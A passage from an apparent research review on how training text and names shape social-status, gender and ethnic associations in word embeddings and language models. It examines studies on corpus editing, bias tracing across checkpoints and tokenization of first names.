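The factor for power and organisation was unexpected, because research on social stratification had paid little attention to organisational capacity as a distinct dimension. It separates people who run institutions from people who make things or perform, rather than high-status jobs from low-status ones. Animators, for example, rank near the top of the ISEI but near the bottom of this factor. "Secretary" has the highest loading despite its middling ISEI score, probably because the word also refers to secretaries of state and secretaries-general.

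Doctors, dentists and pharmacists came out much lower on the first factor than on the ISEI. Kmetty and colleagues suggest two reasons. Illness is unpleasant, which may affect the language around these occupations. People of every class also need treatment, so health workers appear in text alongside all of them. By this measure, a surname that often appears near "doctor" could therefore seem less prestigious than one that often appears near "ecologist".

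Pay never emerged as a factor in Kmetty and colleagues' analysis. When they allowed a fourth factor, it was gender, with receptionists, waitresses and babysitters at one end. A fifth grouped the health occupations together. Occupations in these texts seem to differ more by knowledge and authority than by earnings, as in the books that Kozlowski and colleagues studied.

### Mirror or distortion

Caliskan and colleagues tested how well text reflects the facts about a society, rather than people's beliefs about it. For 50 occupations, they measured how much more strongly each occupation's name was associated with female words than with male words, and compared this with the percentage of women in that occupation in the United States in 2015. The correlation was 0.90. For 50 first names that both sexes use, such as Kelly and Jamie, the same measure had a correlation of 0.84 with the percentage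 of women among people with that name in the 1990 census.

Associations also change as society does. In word vectors trained on a century of text, gender and ethnic stereotypes changed with the American workforce and population. The vectors shifted markedly during the women's movement of the 1960s and 1970s, and again as the Asian-American population grew. Some stereotypes weakened and others strengthened.

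However, a high correlation does not rule out substantial distortion. If writers exaggerated the difference between male and female occupations twofold, or made every occupation seem more male by the same amount, the correlation would still be 0.90. Detecting that kind of error requires a quantity with a natural scale, such as age.

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found that nearly 1.4 million online images and videos presented women as younger than men across occupations and social roles, although the US Census shows no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce. Makeup and photo filters might explain the gap in images, but not in text. The technology news site DIGIT reports that the researchers also examined billions of words from Reddit, Google News, Wikipedia and Twitter, and found that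 words related to youth were much more closely tied to women.

The researchers also had ChatGPT write about 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations, using 16 male and female names. According to a summary by Nature Asia, ChatGPT made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average. When asked to evaluate the résumés, it rated older male applicants more highly than female ones.

Seniority is a common sign of status, so regularly presenting women as younger could lower their apparent rank. The ratings are harder to interpret, because a younger person's résumé would normally list less experience, and a model that preferred longer careers might be judging the résumés consistently. The unfairness would then lie in the details the model had invented from a name. Showing that the name also changed the rating would require comparing résumés that differ only in the name.

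For status, accuracy about beliefs may matter more than accuracy about facts, since status consists largely of shared beliefs. In the 2018 version of *The Geometry of Culture*, for example, the vectors placed techno music towards the White end of the racial direction. This matched the survey responses, even though techno began with Black artists in Detroit.

The people whose beliefs appear in text are not a random sample, though. Kozlowski and colleagues limit their conclusions about the twentieth century to a "literary public" because book authors were a relatively elite group. Bricklayers, far fewer of whom have written books, might rank occupations differently.

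### Word lists, settings and frequency

All these measurements depend on researchers' choices, and some critics think those choices affect the results too much. Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, examined an early measure that averages how closely the words for professions align with a gender direction, ignoring whether each word leans male or female. The score fell towards zero as they increased the number of embedding dimensions, even with the same text. Which of two corpora, Twitter or Wikipedia, scored higher could also change.

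They attribute the fall to the general tendency of cosines to shrink in spaces with more dimensions. The WEAT would be less affected by this, since dividing by the standard deviation cancels any shrinkage common to all the cosines. However, *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

Mirzaev and colleagues also resampled the word lists at random. Text from Reddit's politics forum initially seemed more biased than text from its pictures forum, but the choice of words alone could easily have produced that difference. The programming forum scored higher than the politics forum, and this difference remained after the same check. Comparisons between corpora therefore need a margin of error for the word lists as well as for the text.

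The main findings about names and class hold up fairly well when researchers use different word lists. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) used much larger sets of emotional words and again found European-American names closer to the positive ones. Kozlowski and colleagues got similar results with 10 pairs of opposites and with 40, and it made little difference whether they paired "rich" with "poor" or with "impoverished". *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) used an algorithm to generate tests automatically from a list of names, instead of having researchers choose the words. The racial, gender, religious and age associations it found largely matched the stereotypes people reported in a crowdsourced study.

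Rare words have less certain positions than common ones. The 2018 version of *The Geometry of Culture* argues that a word's position changes only if people write about it differently, not if they just write about it more, but this may be true only on average. Kmetty and colleagues measured how stable each occupation's vector was across two corpora, and found that stability correlated at 0.59 with how often the word appeared. High-status occupations tended to be both more frequent and more stable, so the vectors are least reliable for low-status jobs.

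Porshnev, Kiy and colleagues controlled for word frequency in *Modelling Implicit Bias in Gender–Career Associations*. They used 675 variants of language models, from simple word counts to large language models, to predict the response times of about 802,000 people in an Implicit Association Test on gender and careers. Fewer than half of the variants significantly improved on a baseline that included word frequency, word length and the participants' country. The best variants did well, but a researcher who tried only one could easily have concluded that text does not reflect these associations.

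Surnames and universities are even harder to measure this way. The vectors for "Baker" and "Potter" may reflect the occupations as well as the surnames. Caliskan and colleagues dropped names that were too rare, and the vectors they used had no entries for phrases, which would rule out "Universidad de Guayaquil". Researchers also have to know which surnames to test. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* gives the example of an American expert who might never think to check for caste in Indian last names.

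## Whether the training text causes the model's associations

Finding that a corpus and a model trained on it both link surgeons with men doesn't prove that the model learned the link from the text feature researchers measured. They usually count only one thing in the corpus, such as how often "surgeon" appears near "he", and the model may have learned the link from something else, such as mentions of surgeons' wives. Post-training could also have added it. Retraining the model on altered text is the surest way to test whether the text causes the link, but it is expensive for large models, so many researchers have instead compared a corpus with a finished model or followed a model through its training.

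### Removing documents from a corpus

Word embeddings are cheap enough to retrain many times, and some of the early experiments used them. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, asked how much each document in a corpus contributes to a bias, which they defined as

contribution = bias (whole corpus) − bias (corpus without the document)

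"Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings" estimated how much each article in 20 years of the New York Times contributed to the bias in GloVe's word vectors, because retraining GloVe once for every article would have taken far too long. The method subtracted one article's counts from GloVe's co-occurrence table and calculated how the vectors in the bias test would shift if all the context vectors stayed the same. Keeping the context vectors fixed made it possible to calculate each word's new vector separately.

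They then checked the estimates by removing sets of documents and retraining. They didn't test single articles, because the effect of removing one is smaller than the difference between two training runs on identical text. Their main measure of bias was a version of the Word Embedding Association Test that measures how strongly science is associated with men and the arts with women. The estimated changes in bias closely matched the actual changes, with an r² of at least 0.985 in every set-up. Of the 40 sets chosen for their estimated effect, 38 changed the bias significantly when removed, compared with 2 of the 36 sets chosen at random.

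Removing the 10,000 New York Times articles that contributed most to the association between gender and science or the arts cut its effect size in word2vec vectors from 1.35 to 0.11. Those articles made up less than 1 per cent of the corpus. Many of the influential articles were predictable, such as obituaries of male scientists and a list of an academy's new members, nearly all of them men. Others contained only synonyms of the test's words for science or the arts, so counting direct co-occurrences would not have identified them.

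So few articles were enough partly because of a weakness in the test. It averages over only a handful of words, and removing documents moved the vectors for the rarest of them, such as "astronomy" and "hers", much more than those for common words. A few documents could therefore shift the whole result. Similarly, a few articles about one eminent family could lead a model to associate a rare surname with high status.

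### Comparing a corpus with a model's output

In *How far can bias go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) compared the output of a language model, OLMo 7B, with its published training corpus, Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, they retrieved 100,000 documents and looked for sentences that contained both the occupation and a gendered word such as "she" or "him", discarding texts that mentioned both genders. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. Homemaker had the highest female share, at 85 per cent. Women's share of an occupation's mentions was generally lower than their share of its workers in American employment statistics.

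They then had the model continue openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]" and classified its output in the same way. One of their measures is how far an occupation departs from an even split, which for two genders is the distance between women's share and one half. This distance averaged 0.25 in Dolma, equivalent to a split of 75 to 25, and 0.35 in the model's output.

Their other measure is what they call amplification, averaged over all occupations:

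amplification = women's share in the output − women's share in the corpus

The value is women's share of an occupation in the model's output minus their share in the corpus. If women had 30 per cent in the corpus and 20 per cent in the output, the value would be −10 points. A positive value means a larger share of women in the output than in the corpus, which is not necessarily more bias. The base model (the model before post-training) had a negative value. Thaler and colleagues say that it amplifies bias, meaning that it made the existing shortage of women worse. The later conference version, *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2026), again reports amplification regardless of prompts and settings.

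A model that imitated its training text perfectly could still produce more lopsided pronoun shares than the raw counts in the corpus, because its pronouns would refer to other people less often. In the corpus, the "she" in a sentence about a surgeon may be the patient, but after the prompt "On a typical day, the surgeon", the next pronoun will usually refer to the surgeon. The term "amplification" may therefore be misleading, since it suggests that training exaggerated a pattern in the text.

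The post-trained versions of OLMo wrote about women far more. In the version with the most post-training, women were the majority in most occupations and exceeded their real share. Post-training raised women's share almost everywhere but kept much of the stereotyped ordering, as manual jobs gained the fewest women and health care jobs remained among the most female. The correlation between the corpus and the output fell from strong to moderate. The first measure doesn't show the reversal, because it averages 0.25 both for Dolma, which leans towards men, and for this version, which leans towards women.

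A base model learns about occupations only from its training text, so the text must have contributed to these associations. We can't determine from a correlation across 220 occupations which features of the text were responsible, or whether changing the pronouns would change the associations.

### When the associations appear

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) followed associations through training, using more than 780 checkpoints from several model families. Their two benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, contain pairs of sentences that differ in a few words, such as a claim that old people can't learn new tricks and the same claim about young people. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher length-adjusted probability. A model with no overall preference would score 50 per cent.

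The smallest OLMo 2 model, with one billion parameters, scored 46 per cent on CrowS-Pairs before training, 55 per cent after about half a per cent of pretraining, and 58 per cent after 7 per cent of it. The score was 60 per cent at the end of pretraining and stayed there after post-training. The model's general language ability also improved rapidly during the early rise. Yahia and colleagues suggest that the model learned the stereotypes as part of learning which words go together.

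Changes in a score are more informative than its level. Before any training, the model favoured the stereotyped sentence in only 21 per cent of the pairs about religion. It had not yet learned anything about religion, so something else about the sentences, perhaps the length of the words, must have produced that figure.

To connect the scores with the text, they took a sample of the corpus and calculated the PMI of each group with the stereotyped word and with its opposite, such as "Italy" with "lazy" and with "diligent". They then checked whether the model favoured stereotypes more in the pairs where the difference between the two PMIs was larger, after allowing for word frequency and sentence length. This relationship was absent before training, appeared within the first 2,000 steps, and lasted through the rest of training, both in OLMo 2 and in Pythia, an older family of open models.

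This is better evidence than a comparison with a finished model, because the relationship grew as the model trained on the text. It is still a correlation, though. Pairs of words that often appear together also tend to share neighbours and topics, and the model may have learned from those.

### Chance and the choice of text

Two models trained on the same corpus can differ by chance, because a random seed sets their initial weights and the order in which they process the text. Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models that differed only in their seeds. The overall CrowS-Pairs score had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, but scores for stereotypes about physical appearance, which are based on 72 sentence pairs, spanned 19 points. A single training run is therefore weak evidence that a change in the text caused a change in one kind of bias.

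They also compared 25 models trained on different mixtures and filterings of text, with everything else the same. This tests the effect of changing the text directly, though only coarsely. On CrowS-Pairs, the models scored from 52 to 60 per cent. The lowest score came from a model trained on a heavily filtered version of a web corpus. The model trained on that corpus without the extra filtering scored 59 per cent. On StereoSet, the same filtering lowered the score only from 62 to 60 per cent.

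The effects were also hard to predict. Removing Reddit from Dolma brought the gender scores closer to 50 per cent on both benchmarks but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the top tenth of documents, as ranked by a quality filter, raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points in one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 in another. No mixture brought the overall score down to 50 per cent on either benchmark, which suggests that these stereotypes are spread widely through English text and do not come mainly from a few bad sources.

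### What remains after post-training

Yahia and colleagues also looked inside three small models, from the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, to find out whether post-training replaces the associations or leaves them in place. They used activation patching, which involves running the same sentence through a model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the sentence normally, and the researchers save its activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token.
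2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vector for the group word, such as "Italy", to obscure which group the sentence is about.
3. In the patched run, they repeat the corrupted run but restore one saved activation, and measure how much of the original preference returns.

The recovery is

recovery = (patched preference − corrupted preference) / (clean preference − corrupted preference)

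where the preference is the average difference in log-probability between the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. For gender in OLMo 2, it was 0.24 in the clean run and about 0.15 in the corrupted run. Restoring the group word's activation in the first layer brought it back to about 0.21, a recovery of 70 per cent.

They then inserted activations from the base model into the post-trained model, and vice versa. Recovery at the same point in the network differed by at most 0.024 from what each model achieved with its own activations. The overall strength of the preferences changed by −9 to +14 per cent, depending on the model and the type of stereotype. Whatever the base models had stored about these groups still worked in the post-trained versions.

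Post-training had barely changed these models, so it is unsurprising that their activations were interchangeable. Corresponding weight matrices typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 or more. About 60 per cent of the gender preference in OLMo 2 also remained in the corrupted run. Either the noise did not fully hide the group, or much of the preference was for words that are more likely whichever group the sentence mentions.

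These small changes are compatible with the large ones Thaler and colleagues found. They counted the people a model wrote about when answering questions, whereas Yahia and colleagues measured the probabilities of ready-made sentences. Post-training could change a model's answers considerably without changing those probabilities much.

### Retraining on edited text

Biderman and colleagues (2023), who created Pythia, tested the effect of the text directly by swapping masculine and feminine pronouns in it for a late part of pretraining. This reduced gender bias. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) turned this kind of experiment into a general procedure and applied it to OLMo 2. The model's developers release its checkpoints and the exact order of its training data, so a researcher can return to an earlier checkpoint, edit the next batch of text and continue training.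 Repeated runs on the same text differ slightly because of how the hardware divides the work, so Nadkarni and colleagues averaged over several runs.

The test for gender bias used sentences that mention two professions and a pronoun. In one, for example, a developer argues with a designer because "she" dislikes the design. The model has to identify which person the pronoun refers to. Its bias is the difference in accuracy between sentences where the pronoun fits the stereotype for that person's profession and sentences where it does not.

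For professions on which the model showed bias, the researchers changed the pronouns in every document that mentioned the profession, replacing "he" with "she" for mostly male professions and "she" with "he" for mostly female ones. They then retrained the smaller model for 500 steps and the larger one for 150. The bias fell in both models and for both kinds of profession, but more in the smaller model.

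The pronouns around a profession therefore affect the association, even though many of them must have referred to other people in the same documents. The experiment shows that training text can push an association in a chosen direction. But swapping pronouns removes stereotyped examples and adds counter-examples at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the original association came from the pronouns that were replaced.

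A parallel experiment on facts came closer to measuring this, because it removed documents without adding opposite ones. Nadkarni and colleagues picked facts that the model had just learned, such as the capital of France. They went back to the batch of text immediately before and replaced every document in it that contained both "France" and "Paris", and did the same for the other facts. This affected between 0.5 and 4.7 per cent of documents. After retraining, accuracy on those facts was lower, but still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common answer would achieve.

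Only replacing every document that mentioned either half of a fact, which was 17 to 44 per cent of the batch, prevented the model from learning the facts at all. Moving documents that mentioned both halves into an earlier batch made the model learn many of the facts sooner. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in any of these experiments, so the edits had not simply made the model worse.

The model may have learned the rest of the association from earlier batches, from chains of documents that connect the two terms, or from related words. If it learns about people in the same way, deleting every document in which a surname appears with "surgeon" would weaken the link but not remove it.

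These experiments covered short stretches near the start of training. A model later trained on trillions of words of unedited text might well recover the association, so the edits may need to cover much more of the corpus to have a lasting effect.

### Preferences that word counts do not predict

If co-occurrence with gendered words fully explained a model's gender preferences, those preferences should disappear in sentences whose words aren't strongly associated with either gender. Belem, Seshadri and colleagues tested this on 28 models in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-Related Language?* (2024). Using the Pile, the corpus Pythia was trained on, they subtracted each word's PMI with "he" from its PMI with "she", then kept only sentences in which no word leaned strongly either way. For one of these sentences, "We appreciate that [pronoun]'s here", 22 of the 28 models favoured the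 male version.

A model counted as neutral on a sentence if neither version was more than 1.65 times as probable as the other. The models were neutral on only 9 to 41 per cent of the sentences. A stricter limit on gendered words made little difference.

Belem and colleagues argue that a model that had learned the distribution of its corpus should show no preference in such sentences. This does not follow from equal PMI, because PMI adjusts for how common each pronoun is. If "he" is twice as common as "she" in a corpus, a word with the same PMI for both will appear near "he" twice as often. A model that predicted the text perfectly could then make the male version about twice as probable and fail the neutrality test. Some of the preference for men may therefore come directly from the text.

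That explanation does not explain sentences in which a model prefers "she". Several words that each lean slightly toward the same gender may have a larger combined effect, which the test would miss because it measures only the most gendered word in each sentence. Many of the 28 models also learned from corpora other than the Pile. The study is good evidence that counts of single words near pronouns miss part of what models learn, but that part could still come from the text.

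Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, tested ClinicalBERT, a model adapted to hospital notes. Soetan inserted descriptions of the patient, such as "Black female" or "White male", into 98 sentences from the notes and compared the probabilities the model gave to words such as "agitated", "refused" and "agreed". Soetan classes a difference between groups as a reflection if it goes in the same direction as the difference in the notes, and as a contradiction if it goes the other way.

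Of 32 significant differences, 21 were contradictions between the model and the notes. For example, "refused" appeared about twice as often in notes about Black patients as in notes about White patients, yet the model gave it a lower probability for Black women than for White men. Soetan concludes that most of the bias came from the model itself, not from the data.

The evidence for this is weak. If each difference were as likely to contradict the notes as to reflect them, there would be 21 or more contradictions about 6 per cent of the time. The paper also gives a different number of significant findings, 17, elsewhere. More importantly, Soetan counted words in all the notes about patients whom the hospital had recorded as Black, whereas the model learned from the words that appear around "Black" in the text, and the two could have quite different patterns. The model also started from BERT,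 which had already learned from other text, so an association that contradicts the notes may have come from that text.

### How much of the evidence concerns status

Most of the causal evidence concerns gender and occupation, and little concerns status. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, the closest measure of status is a set of 190 sentence pairs from CrowS-Pairs about socioeconomic status and occupation. The smallest OLMo 2 model favoured the stereotype in 47 per cent of them before training, 68 per cent after 10,000 steps, and 71 per cent both at the end of pretraining and after post-training.

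All 25 mixtures of text produced scores between 63 and 73 per cent on these pairs, so stereotypes about class seem easy to learn from almost any large English corpus. The ten Pythia models that differed only in their random seeds scored between 59 and 64 per cent, so chance could also explain a fair part of the variation between mixtures. The pairs test stereotypes that a sentence states outright, which is quite different from inferring a person's class from a surname.

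Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026), in *LECAT*, ran a cleaner causal test using a made-up group called "valins". They trained a very small model from scratch on simple stories and added text linking valins with being poor. Because the group is fictional, the model could have learned the link only from the added text. When that text just repeated the claim, the model became worse at adjusting to context, as it would need to if, say, a particular valin had inherited a fortune. A mixture that included individual examples, exceptions and explanations made it more flexible. The way a text links a group with poverty may therefore matter, as well as how often it does so.

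Mun and colleagues also examined 199 real associations in existing models, including national and gender stereotypes. Higher PMI in the training corpus correlated with stronger learning only in the larger models. Experiments on models with around a billion parameters may therefore be a poor guide to how much co-occurrence matters in the much larger models that assess job applications.

None of these experiments edits what the text says about a real surname or university, but the pronoun swap would be fairly easy to adapt for this. A researcher could swap the names of two universities throughout a stretch of OLMo 2's training text, retrain the model, and check whether the link with high-ranking jobs moves from one name to the other.

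## What a model takes from a person's name

A name can affect a model's answer in at least four ways. The model may link the name to a famous person, to an ethnic group or gender, or to a social class, or it may have seen the name too rarely to learn much about it. The link to class is the most relevant to status, but swapping one name for another can change all four at once, which makes it hard to tell which one affected the answer. This is especially hard with a politician's first name, a name that several groups share, a rare upper-class surname, or a name the model has never seen.

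### Famous bearers

In *You are grounded!* (2020), Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord gave early language models text that stopped after a first name and recorded the most probable next word. After "A new report from CNN says that Donald", GPT2-XL, an OpenAI model trained on web pages, gave "Trump" a probability of 99 per cent. That is probably a good prediction, since few other Donalds were in the news as often. But the model still gave "Trump" a probability of 34 per cent after "I want to introduce you to my best friend, Donald", although Donald is a common name in the United States.

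The opening of the sentence helped determine which famous person the model named. "Marco" led to "Rubio" in the CNN sentence and to "Polo" in a sentence about a new biography. The training text also affected how often the model gave the right surname. In the CNN sentence, GPT2-XL did so for 62 per cent of a list of people prominent in American news, compared with 7 per cent for the original GPT, which learned from fiction.

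Shwartz and colleagues also had the models continue sentences such as "Donald is a". GPT2-XL's texts about Donald averaged 0.55 on a scale of negative sentiment, compared with 0.33 for the average name. However, the texts about Alice were the most negative, so fame in the news can't be the only source of such differences.

They then wrote 26 reading questions about two people and checked whether swapping the names changed a model's answers. In RoBERTa-large, a model they had trained to answer reading questions, swaps changed 10 per cent of answers overall but 35 per cent of those involving the name Hillary. After the model was trained on a set of puzzles that use names interchangeably, swaps changed only 2.5 per cent of its answers. The right further training may therefore stop a model from using a name's link to a famous person where that link is irrelevant.

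*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) suggests where a network might store such links. It lists individual neurons, mostly in the first few layers, for people such as Barack Obama and Donald Trump, and others for first names alone, such as David and Jacob. A model might therefore connect a name with a person before attention has brought in much information from the surrounding text.

A model can also infer a person's group from famous people with a similar name. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) describes a method in which a model recalls famous people with the same or a similar name and uses their nationalities to help predict an unknown person's nationality. A shared name can also affect how models respond to politicians. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models responded most similarly to politicians who shared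 a first name, such as Piotr or Brian, and often less similarly to politicians from the same party. The paper explains that models fall back on the name when they know little about the person, which is usually the case with a job applicant.

### Names that several groups share

Current models are good at guessing a person's ethnicity from a name. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) tested models on the names and counties of American voters who had stated their race when they registered. In a Florida sample with equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters, Gemini 3.0 Flash classified 83.8 per cent correctly. The standard statistical method, which combines tables of names by race with the racial make-up of the area, got 78.0 per cent right. Without the county, Gemini still got 82.8 per cent right, so nearly all the information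 came from the name.

Accuracy was lower for groups that share names. In a Lebanese sample covering seven religious sects, Gemini correctly identified the sect of 97 per cent of Armenian Orthodox voters but only 34 per cent of Greek Catholics, whose names resemble those of other sects. When names overlapped, models tended to choose the largest group.

The same model can also classify the same names very differently depending on its reasoning setting. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 mini classified 73 per cent of American voters correctly. At a high reasoning setting, it labelled 91 per cent of them White, and its accuracy fell to 33 per cent. It had evidently learned the links between names and groups but did not always use them. Dasanaike asked for the group outright, so these results don't show what a model infers unprompted.

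Context matters most when a name's gender is ambiguous. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) measured the vectors of 470 first names, ranging from almost always male to almost always female, along a gender direction in four open models. The prompts were sentences such as "Dakota is a nurse. Is Dakota male or female?" These models process text from left to right, so only the vector for the second "Dakota" can reflect the occupation. That vector moved towards the gender of most workers in the occupation. In every model except OLMo, the vectors for ambiguous names moved more than those for strongly male or female names.

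Names also affected the models' guesses about occupations. An and colleagues put each name into 270 biographies for each of 28 occupations and asked the models for the person's occupation. Llama-3.1-8B recognised dietitians more often when the name was more typically female, and pastors more often when it was more typically male. Given one biography of a nutrition coach, it answered "personal trainer" for Hunter and "dietitian" for Bonnie.

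The gender of the name's vector only partly predicted these errors. For example, it did not predict the bias about nurses, and it predicted one about physicians that did not appear in the answers. The closeness of a surname's vector to high-status jobs might be just as unreliable a predictor of how a model judges the person.

### Class and the rare elite surname

The link between a name and class is hard to isolate because names that suggest a class tend to suggest a race too. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) asked models what the names in their test signalled. The models identified the intended race almost perfectly, and their impressions of socioeconomic status varied with that race. Morla and colleagues therefore treat any difference in scores as a response to everything a name suggests, not to race alone.

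Direct questions about class have given weaker evidence. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a lower-class answer 12 per cent of the time for Black people and 4 per cent for White people. If each group had 50 responses, as White people did in the GPT-4o mini results, that is six answers against two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

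India offers better evidence that models can infer rank from a name, because caste is both a group and a rank. Dasanaike asked Gemini to sort people into the four categories that India uses for reserved seats and jobs. Gemini was right for 75 per cent of people in land records from Bihar, where names often indicate caste, and for 58 per cent of village council heads in Rajasthan, where they often do not.

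Names can also signal wealth within an ethnic group. Dasanaike found that Hispanic voters with White-sounding names tend to live in wealthier neighbourhoods. Replacing a typically Hispanic surname with a White-sounding one may therefore lead a model to infer that a person is wealthier, even if it still infers that the person is Hispanic.

Most people with a rare elite surname may be rich, but a model that has seldom seen the name may not have learned this. It might instead rely on one famous bearer, on surnames that look similar, or on how it treats unfamiliar names in general. A higher score for the surname would not show which of these was responsible, so Abdullah X included rare surnames without prestige in the Chilean experiment. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), also set in Chile, combines each gender with names that earlier research had tied to high or low status. This varies class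 while keeping nationality the same, though the model may still be more familiar with some names than others.

### Rare names

Names that researchers treat as equivalent can differ greatly in frequency. *Unmasking the Mask* (2021) counted words in Wikipedia and a large collection of books, which together were a common training corpus for early models. "James" appeared 491,860 times and "Jamal" 6,292 times, a ratio of 78 to 1. "Carl" was seven times as frequent as "Tyrone".

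How common a name is affects how a model represents it. Before pretraining, developers build a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and they usually give single tokens to character sequences that are common in a sample of text. A common name is therefore more likely to have its own token, and the model learns that token's starting vector from every occurrence of the name. The tokenizer splits a rare name into pieces that also appear in other words, and the model has to combine them.

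Wolfe and Caliskan connected this with race and gender in 2021. According to the summary in *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023), they found that White men's names were the most frequent in pretraining corpora and so were more likely to be single tokens. They also found that models represented names differently depending on both group and tokenization. A difference in how a model represents two names could therefore come from the group, the tokens or both.

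An and Rudinger tried to separate these. They chose 686 first names, with up to 30 for each combination of race, gender and number of tokens. They inserted the names into multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, in which the name should not affect the answer, and recorded which words in a wrong answer tended to mislead the model. With Nichelle in the story, for example, the model chose a wrong answer containing "violent" 183 times out of 5,457. They did this for 736 words to build a profile of each name.

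They then checked whether a simple classifier could use the profiles to tell two sets of names apart. For BERT, an early Google model, the classifier was close to 100 per cent accurate in most comparisons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Black and White women's names had different profiles even when all of them were single tokens. Names from the same race and gender also had different profiles when their numbers of tokens differed. Results for two other models were similar but weaker.

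Neither the group nor the number of tokens fully explains the effect of the other. Near-perfect separation shows that the differences were consistent, but it does not show that they were large or that one group fared worse. An and Rudinger also did not match the names on frequency, so the effect of token count may partly reflect how often the model had seen a name. When they retrained BERT on questions in which every kind of name appeared equally often, the differences largely remained, which suggests that they came from pretraining.

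### Emily and Emilee

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, studied the same problem in recent models and matched names more closely. For example, a tokenizer may have a single token for "Emily" but split "Emilee", which sounds the same, into "Emi" and "lee". They checked 497,583 first names, mostly from Florida's voter register, against 12 tokenizers. Some of these treat names identically, so there were only eight distinct patterns. Only 23,095 names, about 5 per cent, were single tokens in at least one tokenizer, and 4,052 were single tokens in all 12.

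Among 7,469 fairly common names with a clear link to one race and gender, the share that were a single token in at least one tokenizer varied widely:

| Group most associated with the name | Women's names | Men's names |
|---|---|---|
| White | 35.1% | 64.8% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 35.6% | 57.3% |
| Hispanic | 16.7% | 37.5% |
| Black | 12.1% | 25.2% |

Differences remained after adjusting for the length of each name and the number of voters who had it. The odds of being a single token were 3.4 times as high for men's names as for women's, and 0.42 times as high for Black names as for White ones. However, the number of voters with a name doesn't reliably show how often it appears in text. If writers mention men more often than women, men's names will be more common in the corpus than the voter register suggests, which could explain part of the gap between men's and women's names.

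Nayeem and Rafiei then built 200 pairs of names, each with one single-token name and one name of two or three tokens. Both names in a pair came from the same race and gender group and were similar in length and in number of voters. The models received identical information about each person, followed by an unfinished sentence such as "In one adjective, Emily seems". Instead of waiting for the answer, Nayeem and Rafiei converted the activations at a middle layer into probabilities for a short list of adjectives and calculated

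score = sum over adjectives of (probability × weight)

The weights came from a sentiment dictionary. For a fellowship application, "excellent" had a weight of 5.00, "promising" 0.94 and "lacking" −3.13. Moving two percentage points of probability from "promising" to "excellent" would raise the score by 0.02 × (5.00 − 0.94), or about 0.08. The medical assessment used the opposite signs, so words such as "worried" raised the score and a higher score meant greater concern.

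They used half the pairs to choose the adjectives and the layer, and the other half for the results. The table gives the average score of the single-token names minus that of the longer ones:

| Task | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-3B | Average | Average at the final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | 0.366 | 0.026 | 0.001 | 0.131 | −0.027 |
| Hiring | 0.200 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.072 | −0.100 |
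| Medical concern | 0.170 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.059 | −0.213 |
| Lending | 0.154 | 0.002 | −0.003 | 0.051 | 0.081 |

The average gaps in the middle layers were all positive, but they came almost entirely from Qwen. The average gap was positive for all eight combinations of race and gender and largest for Black names. Gaps in the first half of the pairs closely predicted those in the second half, so a few unusual names did not produce the result.

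The advantage of single-token names in hiring had reversed by the final output. In a wider comparison, seven of eight models gave multi-token names the higher hiring score in their final output. The number of tokens in a name is clearly related to these models' internal processing, but having a single token does not reliably help an applicant.

Nayeem and Rafiei tested whether the models use the information that the score measures by having each model choose between two candidates with identical files. They found the direction in the activations that separates favourable from unfavourable adjectives, added it to the activations for one name and subtracted it from those for the other, then did the reverse. Qwen and Llama were about 15 percentage points more likely to choose a candidate when the direction was added to the activations for that candidate's name than when it was subtracted, and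 Ministral was 9 points more likely. The probabilities changed as expected for all 200 pairs in Qwen and Llama and for 195 in Ministral.

The models' choices therefore depend partly on this direction. But the researchers chose how far to push along it, so the experiment doesn't show that the natural difference between Emily and Emilee is large enough to change a choice.

Nayeem and Rafiei do not claim that tokenization alone causes the gaps, because they could not observe how often each name appeared in the models' training text. A name that is common in text is more likely to get its own token, and the model also has more to learn from. Frequency could therefore produce both the single token and the different score. The researchers also did not match the names on class, age or fame. Emily Brontë and Emily Dickinson are famous, for example, and the spelling "Emilee" may suggest a different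 generation or class. A stronger test would train two models on the same text, one with a tokenizer that splits "Emily" and one with a tokenizer that keeps it whole.

### A name the model has never seen

A model can infer something about a person even from an uncommon name. Dasanaike looked separately at voters whose surnames were missing from the US Census list, which leaves out surnames with fewer than 100 bearers. Gemini classified 86.5 per cent of these voters correctly, a slightly higher share than for voters with common surnames. The standard method, which had to rely on the area alone, classified 42.9 per cent correctly.

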